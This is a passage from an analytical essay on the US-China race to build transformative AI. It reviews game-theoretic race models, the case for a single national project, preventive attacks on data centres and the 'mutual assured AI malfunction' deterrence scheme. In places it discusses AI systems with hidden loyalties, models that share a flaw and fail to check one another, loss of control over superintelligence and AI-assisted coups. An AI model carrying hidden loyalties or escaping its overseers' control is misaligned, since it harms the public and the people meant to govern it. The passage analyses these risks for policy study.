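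The argument is weaker when the law is out of date. "All lawful uses" protects citizens only as far as existing law does, and the executive is usually the first to decide what the law allows. Neither court ruled on whether the military should let AI kill without human approval or watch Americans on a vast scale. Congress could settle both questions with a statute that would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

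Without such a law, a company's refusal is a poor safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. If the best model were far ahead of the others, he couldn't replace it so easily, but he would have much more reason to use legal powers to seize it. The dispute suggests that a president who wanted an obedient superintelligence would meet resistance from some companies and judges, perhaps for months. That may give the courts enough time to rule in a slow contest, but it might not in an intelligence explosion.

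### One national project or several

Some advocates of racing want the government to combine the leading laboratories into one project. A congressional commission proposed something similar, a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge before superintelligence arrived.

A single project would be faster, at least at first. If five equal laboratories pooled their chips, the project would have five times the computing power of any one of them. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, as assumed earlier, this is worth about 18 months of progress. But the gain comes only once, and the country would lose whatever it gets from having five teams try different ideas. Segal warns that if the government politicises its relationship with the laboratories or oversteps, it will slow innovation and make foreigners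 trust American technology less.

Security is probably the better argument for having a single laboratory. If each of five laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it is 41 per cent. A single laboratory with equally good security would face a 10 per cent risk, and the government could guard it better. But every foreign spy would then have the same target. The Manhattan Project was centralised and secret, and Klaus Fuchs still gave its bomb design to the Soviet Union.

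A single project would also end the race between American companies, so its managers could stop to check a worrying result without a domestic competitor overtaking them. Chinese competitors might still be close enough to make them hurry.

The case against a single project is that it deliberately gives a few leaders exclusive access to the country's best AI. Nobody outside would have comparable AI to check their claims, find a hidden loyalty or resist a coup. With several projects, more people might try to take power, but each would have to contend with the AI that the others control. This protection depends on the projects having similarly capable AI. If one began an intelligence explosion six months before the rest, the country would in practice have a single project.

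Having several AI projects protects people better against ambitious humans than against misaligned AI, because models with the same flaw would not keep each other in check. Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so those methods might fail in every model at once.

A government could get much of the security of a single project without merging the companies, by guarding several laboratories to the same standard and buying from more than one. It would lose the pooled chips and the freedom to pause. That may be too much to give up for someone who thinks China is a few months behind and about to catch up. But someone who thinks the American lead is fairly safe, or who worries more about a president or a chief executive than about China, has little reason to accept a single project.

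If the government builds transformative AI and gives ten people access, it matters a lot who appoints them. If the president can dismiss all ten, the president effectively controls the system alone. The project could instead require agreement from people who answer separately to the president, Congress, the courts and the companies, and let all of them read a record of every instruction. These requirements would make the system slower to use in an emergency, when a president would most want to act without the others' agreement.

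## How beliefs about the winner change the incentive to race

Two governments can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe, so both arm. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in the software of its own power stations before an enemy does. The same model could find flaws in China's power stations. China can't tell which use the United States intends, so it trains a similar model, and the United States concludes that it was right to hurry.

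Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the problem is especially bad when states can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI is a clear case, since a data centre looks the same from a satellite whatever its computers are doing. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

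Sometimes the fear is justified because the rival does want to dominate. A government usually can't be sure, so it has to act on its beliefs about whether the rival will race, how bad the rival's victory would be and how much danger racing adds. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of this choice to work out which beliefs make racing sensible, though the models can't establish which beliefs are true.

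### Four versions of one table

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the advocates' view of the race and then change the payoffs step by step. Each of two states chooses whether to race. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| Version | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
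| With the added risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The advocates' version is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

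Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think advocates underestimate the danger. One reason is that if a race makes AI progress twice as fast, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a state that feels unable to stop when a model fails them. But lowering the payoff doesn't change what each state should do, because 1 is still better than 0.

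They then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because racing is still never worse than holding back in the table. The payoff is the same if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A state that saw any chance of its rival racing would therefore still race.

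Their conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, which they also defend, that a state's holding back makes its rival more likely to do the same. They intend the payoffs only as rankings, but treating them as quantities shows how strong this effect would have to be. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of holding back even when the first state races, racing is worth 1.4 on average (20 per cent of 3 plus 80 per cent of 1). Holding back is worth more only if it raises the rival's chance of holding back to at least 47 per cent.

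The last version raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, to reflect what deterrence and cooperation could achieve. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Each state now does best by holding back if the other holds back and racing if the other races. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will hold back is above one in three, even if the first state cannot influence that chance. However, the payoff of 5 depends on the assumption that cooperation would work, which is much of what advocates of racing doubt.

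The order of the two worst outcomes also affects the incentive to race. In all four versions, a mutual race ranks above letting the rival race alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. If a mutual race were worth −1 and the other payoffs stayed as in the third version, holding back would never be worse than racing.

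*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a more pessimistic version of the prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. Since safety work slows progress, each state cuts it to the minimum. But the formula includes no cost for a disaster. A state that cares only about security in this sense would therefore neglect safety even if the rivalry coefficient were zero, because its security would still depend on its own capability.

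### How enmity reduces safety

Governments and companies can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a level of capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety.

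Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going just below *s* − *D*. The follower would then succeed safely with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so this is also what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*). It therefore undercuts the leader when

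*s* − *D* > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. For a gap of 0.2 the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower has no reason to undercut the leader.

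Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity affects this calculation. A leading team that frightens its rival has to take more risks to stay ahead, even if it isn't very worried about losing. American leaders who talk about global dominance may therefore be making their own laboratories less safe, if Chinese leaders believe them.

The model also supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead lets a state be cautious. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 can be completely safe. But the model takes the gap as given and leaves out any risks a state would have to take to widen it.

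The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The next table gives that chance, calculated from the paper's formulas, when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
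| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners on safety, because a small cut could decide the race. If they don't even know their own capabilities, they can't tell whether a cut would make any difference.

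Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will use a technology it has not yet learned to make safe only if it catches up with the leader.

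The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. None of the percentages is a forecast, because nobody knows how to measure capability and safety in the same units, or how much speed a laboratory gains by skipping a particular test.

### How much danger is victory worth?

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a state's incentive to race depends on what it thinks of its rival. Suppose racing would raise the state's chance of building transformative AI first from 40 to 80 per cent. The state assigns a value of 1 to steering the outcome itself, *v* to its rival steering it, and 0 to a loss of control. For simplicity, the risk of losing control is the same whoever builds the AI.

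If the state does not race, it can expect 0.4 + 0.6*v*, multiplied by the chance that the builder keeps control. If it races, it can expect 0.8 + 0.2*v*, multiplied by a lower chance of keeping control. Racing is better for the state only if the chance of keeping control with racing, divided by the chance without it, is greater than (0.4 + 0.6*v*) / (0.8 + 0.2*v*).

| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Share of the former chance of control that must remain | Highest acceptable risk of losing control, if it was 10% before |
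|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 14% |

A president who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control to a machine should accept a very dangerous race, while one who thinks it would be nearly as good as an American victory should accept almost no extra danger. These two presidents could give opposite orders even if they agreed on every technical question. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, *v* is 1 minus enmity.

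Some people might put *v* below zero. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might similarly accept "a double-digit risk of losing control". If *v* were −0.5, racing would be worthwhile even if it raised the risk of losing control from 10 to 87 per cent.

The benefit of racing matters as much as the danger. If racing raised the chance of being first only from 40 to 50 per cent, a state with *v* at 0.5 would need to keep 93 per cent of its former chance of control, instead of 78, for racing to be worthwhile. If the rival also raced in response and the chance of being first fell back to 40 per cent, racing would gain the state nothing, and any added danger would make it a mistake.

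An advocate of racing could fairly object that the rival may race first, and the state would then have to race just to get back to 40 per cent. The choice therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do.

### When the danger outweighs the prize

Abraham and colleagues wanted a model that people on both sides of the argument could use. In it, two countries choose at the same time between normal and accelerated development. Exactly one of them builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, war and loss of control.

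Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, so it is worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) before counting the danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this value is more than *c*, and in a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is less. In the coordination game, mutual caution and a mutual race are both stable.

For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the threshold is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. If *c* is 1, two cautious countries get 6 each, but either could get 6.6 by accelerating alone, so caution won't last. If *c* is 3, a country that accelerated alone would get only 4.6, so caution can last.

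However, no value of *c*, even one that stands for extinction, would make a country in this model hold back once its rival has accelerated, because the first country to accelerate causes all the harm and the second adds none. In reality, two reckless projects would probably be more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility among the model's limitations, and it might well change their result.

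The paper also includes a version in which AGI may arrive in any of many rounds and countries benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 1, as in the example where caution breaks down. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution can last as long as it brings at least 0.07 more in ordinary benefits per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution has to bring at least 0.6 more. So where the prize outweighs the danger, believing that AGI is close makes restraint harder, even if nothing else has changed.

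Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a state either pauses or races. Pausing removes all risk of catastrophe, while racing brings a 15 per cent risk if the state wins, a figure they base on surveys of experts. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the winner takes all, a safe defeat is worth 0.

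The model also includes uncertainty about the technology. When that uncertainty is low, a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

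Between the two thresholds, each state prefers to do whatever the other does.

If the winner takes all, *C* determines how much risk of catastrophe a state facing certain defeat would accept in a gamble between victory and catastrophe. It would accept up to 38 per cent if *C* is 1.6, and about 10 per cent if *C* is 8.9. In the first row of the table, states that would accept more than a 38 per cent risk will race whatever the other does, and states that would not accept even a 10 per cent risk will pause whatever the other does. States in between need to trust each other.

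The thresholds also depend on the assumed risk of racing. If it were 5 per cent instead of 15, the lower threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, so a state would have to fear catastrophe more before it was willing to join a pause.

The incentives change when one state is ahead. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is 0.1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If both states pause, the follower has a 12 per cent chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38 per cent. When *C* is 3, the follower races and the leader pauses, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Critics of a unilateral pause fear this outcome, but in this case the leader still does better by pausing than by racing too.

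Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This evidence shows that worry has spread, but not that the officials who would order a race think catastrophe is several times as bad as defeat. The warning in *Qiushi* and Trump's remark that superintelligence "may be too super" are more relevant because their sources are closer to power, but neither led to a pause.

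### Stopping when the other side stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model why two companies that both want to stop might fail to do so, and suggest that the model may also apply to countries.

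Each company in the model improves its technology until it decides to stop, after which it can't start again. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and the risk of a disaster depends on the more advanced company's technology. At first the profits are worth the risk, so both continue. Eventually each would rather stop, as long as the other stops too.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. The first to stop knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too, because it will no longer have a competitor to keep up with. But if companies are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, the one that stops first may fall far behind before the other responds, so it can be rational for both to continue until a disaster happens.

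Trust matters too, because each company may suspect that the other will never stop. When trust is low, both companies race until the disaster in every outcome of the model. When trust is middling, they might stop at once or race until the disaster. When trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at middling levels of trust, because each company may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop.

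The benefit of openness depends on what it reveals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that a rival is close behind makes the leader less careful, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival stop makes it safe to stop too. A government could therefore have good reason to let inspectors confirm that a training run has ended while keeping its best model's abilities secret. But real pauses are less reassuring than those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a country can restart.

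*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. In the experiment, 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

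The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor, and the researchers estimate that the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was less robust.

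Fernández Domingos and Han's game provides some evidence that people become more reckless when a rival is reckless. It is fairly weak evidence about governments, and the findings about opponents came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The game also left out a central feature of the AI race, which is that one side's unsafe choices can endanger the other. In the game, an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it. A government that expected a rival's recklessness to kill its own citizens might respond differently, perhaps by offering a deal.

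### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single actor with one set of aims, but a chief executive may profit from a race that makes the country less safe, and a president may care more about the next election than about 2040. These leaders can start a race that would be a mistake for the country as a whole.

The models also usually assume that both sides see the same situation. But an American official may think the winner takes all, while a Chinese official thinks AI is a useful technology like electricity. The American would then be preparing for a contest the Chinese official has never considered. The game could change suddenly if either side adopted the other's view.

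The one-shot models also end the race when someone builds the first AGI or superintelligence, so they leave out the danger from a careless second builder and the possibility that the loser steals the winner's model. Many models have no middle course between racing and holding back, such as developing AI quickly but refusing to deploy it without thorough tests. None of the models described here includes the option for a state to attack its rival's data centres.

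Some of these omissions make racing look better than it is, because a state that hurries also speeds up its rival if the rival can steal each new model. Others make restraint look easier than it is, because real states may cheat on a pause and hide it. It would therefore be a mistake to base a policy on a threshold from a paper, such as 1.6 or 8.9.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing to AGI could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If Washington says China is racing, and then races in response, Beijing may conclude that it has to race too. Rendall and colleagues similarly think China may feel compelled to join a race if Americans keep insisting that one is under way.

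Whether this could happen depends on which game the two countries are playing. In the advocates' version of the payoff table, each state races whatever it expects the other to do, so talk could not cause the race. In the stag hunt, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With the payoffs in the table, a state that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to hold back should hold back too. If a few belligerent speeches lower that estimate to 30 per cent, it should race. The other side will then see it racing, and the speeches will seem to have been right.

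Talk could also do damage by raising enmity, even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of whether the other side is racing. A rival who hears a promise to achieve "global dominance" learns what defeat might mean. In the example with a gap of 0.2, increasing the follower's enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent.

Mistaken beliefs about a rival have fed an arms race before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials thought the Soviet Union was moving far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only about 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built even more missiles. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build them, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so American fears were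 at most part of the cause.

The evidence on whether talk of an AI race can start one is mixed. Americans have been warning of a Chinese race to AGI since at least 2017, and the Chinese state still doesn't appear to be racing, which is evidence against the idea that talk alone is enough. The talk has had more effect in the United States, where it helped to justify chip controls and opposition to regulation. Beijing has more reason to respond to these measures than to speeches. It has begun to take more interest in AGI, but ChatGPT's commercial success might have led it to do so without any talk of a race in Washington.

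Advocates of racing can reply that keeping quiet would not help if China is going to race anyway. This is correct if China's choice is already fixed, but advocates have to show that, and China's behaviour so far suggests otherwise. Critics sometimes write as if Americans could prevent a race by no longer talking about one. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first superintelligence would let its owner rule the world, they would have a reason to hurry even if every American official spoke only of cooperation.

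A government that was secretly racing would also have good reason to promise restraint, so its rival should give such a promise little weight. The rival would learn more if the government did something that a racing state would be reluctant to do, such as letting foreign inspectors see how it was using its largest data centres.

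## What a state may do when it expects to come second

A state that expects to lose the race to transformative AI could hurry or give up, but it could also attack the leader's project, steal what the leader has built, or prepare to live safely beside a stronger rival.

A preventive attack is a state's use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is a response to an attack that the state believes is imminent. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq was still years from having a nuclear weapon, so the attack was preventive. Israel described its strike on Egypt's air force in June 1967 as pre-emptive because Egypt had massed troops near the border, though historians disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack. Bombing a data centre to stop a rival from training a superintelligence would be preventive, because the superintelligence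 wouldn't exist yet.

Governments sometimes study preventive attacks and then decide against them. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered ways of destroying China's nuclear installations. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

### Why the expected loser might attack

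The more decisive a state thinks AI will be, the more it stands to gain by stopping a rival. Suppose a government considers domination by its rival just as bad as a nuclear war. Suppose also that an attack would halve the chance of domination, since the rival might still rebuild in time, but would carry a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war.

| Chance of domination without an attack | Chance of domination or nuclear war after an attack |
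|---|---|
| 80% | 52% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 30% | 32% |

With these invented figures, an attack makes sense only if the chance of domination is above one in three. A government that sees AI as a useful technology like electricity would put that chance near zero, so it would have no reason to attack.

The leader could make an attack less attractive by persuading its rival that it would not abuse its power. For example, the rival might see a 60 per cent chance that the leader will become able to dominate it. If the rival is certain that the leader would then do so, it should attack. If it thinks the leader is only 50 per cent likely to do so, the chance of being dominated falls to 30 per cent and an attack is no longer worthwhile.

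Such a promise is hard to make believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that whatever the leader stakes on keeping its word may look trivial once it has overwhelming power. States usually keep promises partly because they will need other states to trust them again, but a state that could dominate the others would need their trust much less. Even leaders who make the promise sincerely might later change their minds or be replaced by people who won't keep it.

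A rival may not need complete reassurance, though. If it doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or expects to catch up in a few years, it needs only enough reassurance to keep it from attacking.

A private company's progress could also provoke an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that Chinese military writers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders think the same way, a breakthrough at an American laboratory could frighten them even if the US government had little to do with it.

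### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous. They don't defend those reasons. They borrow them from advocates of racing and work out what else would follow:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This requires a very sudden leap in ability, because rivals could otherwise keep up, and it requires AI that can defeat nuclear deterrents.
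2. Governments are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival will therefore see a superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, which gives it reason to attack before the project succeeds.
4. If the project survives, its builder may lose control of the result. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be terrible to lose control of, and a sudden leap would leave little time to make it safe.
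5. If the builder keeps control, the few people who command the AI gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.
6. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

Whether holding back is safer depends on how large the dangers are. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so a government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. But if going ahead also carried a 15 per cent risk of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be about 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be safer.

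Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without risking war, and see a problem with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the state would then have no reason to race. The state might try to keep its project secret, but rivals could watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Rivals might expect to win themselves, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

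The reply about rivals that haven't noticed doesn't cover every case. An American official could believe that China isn't racing now but will start in two years, and want to finish before then. This is a coherent reason to race, although the American project might itself make China notice.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a state that feels threatened will attack. A state needs more certainty to justify a war than to justify a race. In the example above, a government that saw a 30 per cent chance of domination would have good reason to spend heavily on AI, but it would be foolish to attack anyone. Advocates of racing rarely claim to be certain that superintelligence would be decisive, and a Chinese leader with the same doubts would probably not risk the destruction of Beijing by attacking.

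Katzke and Futerman reply that an attacker might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. But the attack would have to stop the project without provoking massive retaliation, and the attacker could not be sure that any attack would do both. They also cite a war game about AI in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. That is a little worrying, although the players may have been more willing to fight because their own cities were not at risk.

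The steps about loss of control and concentrated power are the stronger part of the argument, because a government that won the race without a war would still face both dangers.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), concludes that the probability of war is low. It considers how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The newsletter Import AI quotes the study's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring enormous growth and a decisive military edge, and even more likely if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. According to the newsletter, this creates a dilemma, because explaining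 powerful AI to politicians could make them more willing to attack.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI could use it to plan the attack and defend against retaliation, advantages that a state that expects to come second lacks. The trailing state may therefore have as much to fear from a preventive attack as the leader does, which gives it another reason to hurry or hide its work.

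The risk of retaliation is the most obvious reason to doubt that a state would attack. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on AGI and once worked on national security for the Obama administration, said that American agencies should consider what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including military strikes on data centres. He acknowledged that such a strike could lead to full-scale war. According to Yam News (2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state-owned Global Times, replied that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland and American bases in Asia. Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and he said such warnings were meant to deter an attack, but an American president could hardly assume that China would do nothing.

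Sabotage by hackers or infiltrators may seem safer. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks on an AGI project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The victim might not know who was responsible. But a secret attack that delays a project by a few weeks is of little use to a state that is a year behind.

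A state also has to know when to attack, and it can't learn this from satellite pictures of a data centre. If it attacks too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial product, and if it waits too long, the new AI may be able to stop the attack. A cautious government would wait, but a frightened one might assume the worst and attack.

The RAND and Perry World House volume edited by Jim Mitre and others contains conflicting views on which response is more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because it makes everyone cut corners. In another chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't disarm a nuclear power, a government that thinks its rival is about to disarm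 it with AI may still attack.

Finally, an attack may not achieve much. Destroying a data centre doesn't kill the researchers who know how to train the model, and copies of its weights may exist elsewhere. After the Osirak raid, Iraq put more people and money into its nuclear programme and did the work in secret. A state that bombed a rival's largest data centre might likewise face a bigger project a few years later, at sites it couldn't locate.

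In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a state would bomb data centres in China or the United States, which are both nuclear powers.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a scheme meant to make the threat of attack a source of stability. It is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares attack another because the victim could still destroy it. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling training runs and go as far as physically attacking data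 centres.

A rival would have reason to sabotage the project even if it did not fear domination, because it might expect the builder to lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already close to this situation and want to make it less dangerous. They recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see more of what happens inside them.

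IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into parts. China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence, so it sabotages American projects or threatens to. The United States then backs down because it doesn't want a world war. If this is true, the United States won't build superintelligence alone. IAPS distinguishes this prediction from the recommendation that the two countries advance slowly together, with the threat of sabotage deterring either from moving faster. Someone could accept the prediction and still think that governments should try to escape this arrangement.

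Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reject the recommendation and doubt the prediction. Mazarr restates their main criticisms in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*:

- Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, so the threat isn't credible.
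- Neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
- A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage it to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker if the attacker wants only to delay its rival. The biggest training runs need enormous data centres, which are few and easy to find. But a state that relied on delay would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk widening the war.

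Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS think MAIM is a weaker deterrent than mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine it is modelled on. A nuclear attack is hard to miss and the retaliation would be devastating, whereas a state might overlook its rival's progress in AI and can't be sure that sabotage would work. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more sympathetic, but thinks states would have to change the scheme before it could deter anyone, notably by setting clearer limits on AI projects.

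In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claimed that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This reasonably answers anyone who thinks the danger would disappear if people stopped talking about MAIM. Root's (2026) model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives the reply some support, since in its simplest version both sides do best by sabotaging each other. But the reply doesn't answer the objection that a policy of sabotage would make governments more willing to act on bad information. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that the reply ignores the possibility that a state could earn some trust.

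MAIM may also fail if the winner takes everything. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence would then stop working, because each side would rather launch an unfinished, unsafe AI than let the other launch first. This would be true if a state expected to finish before its rival could respond. MAIM therefore depends on states sabotaging rival projects early, when it is hardest to know whether sabotage is necessary.

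### Making second place survivable

Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides always being ready to strike first.

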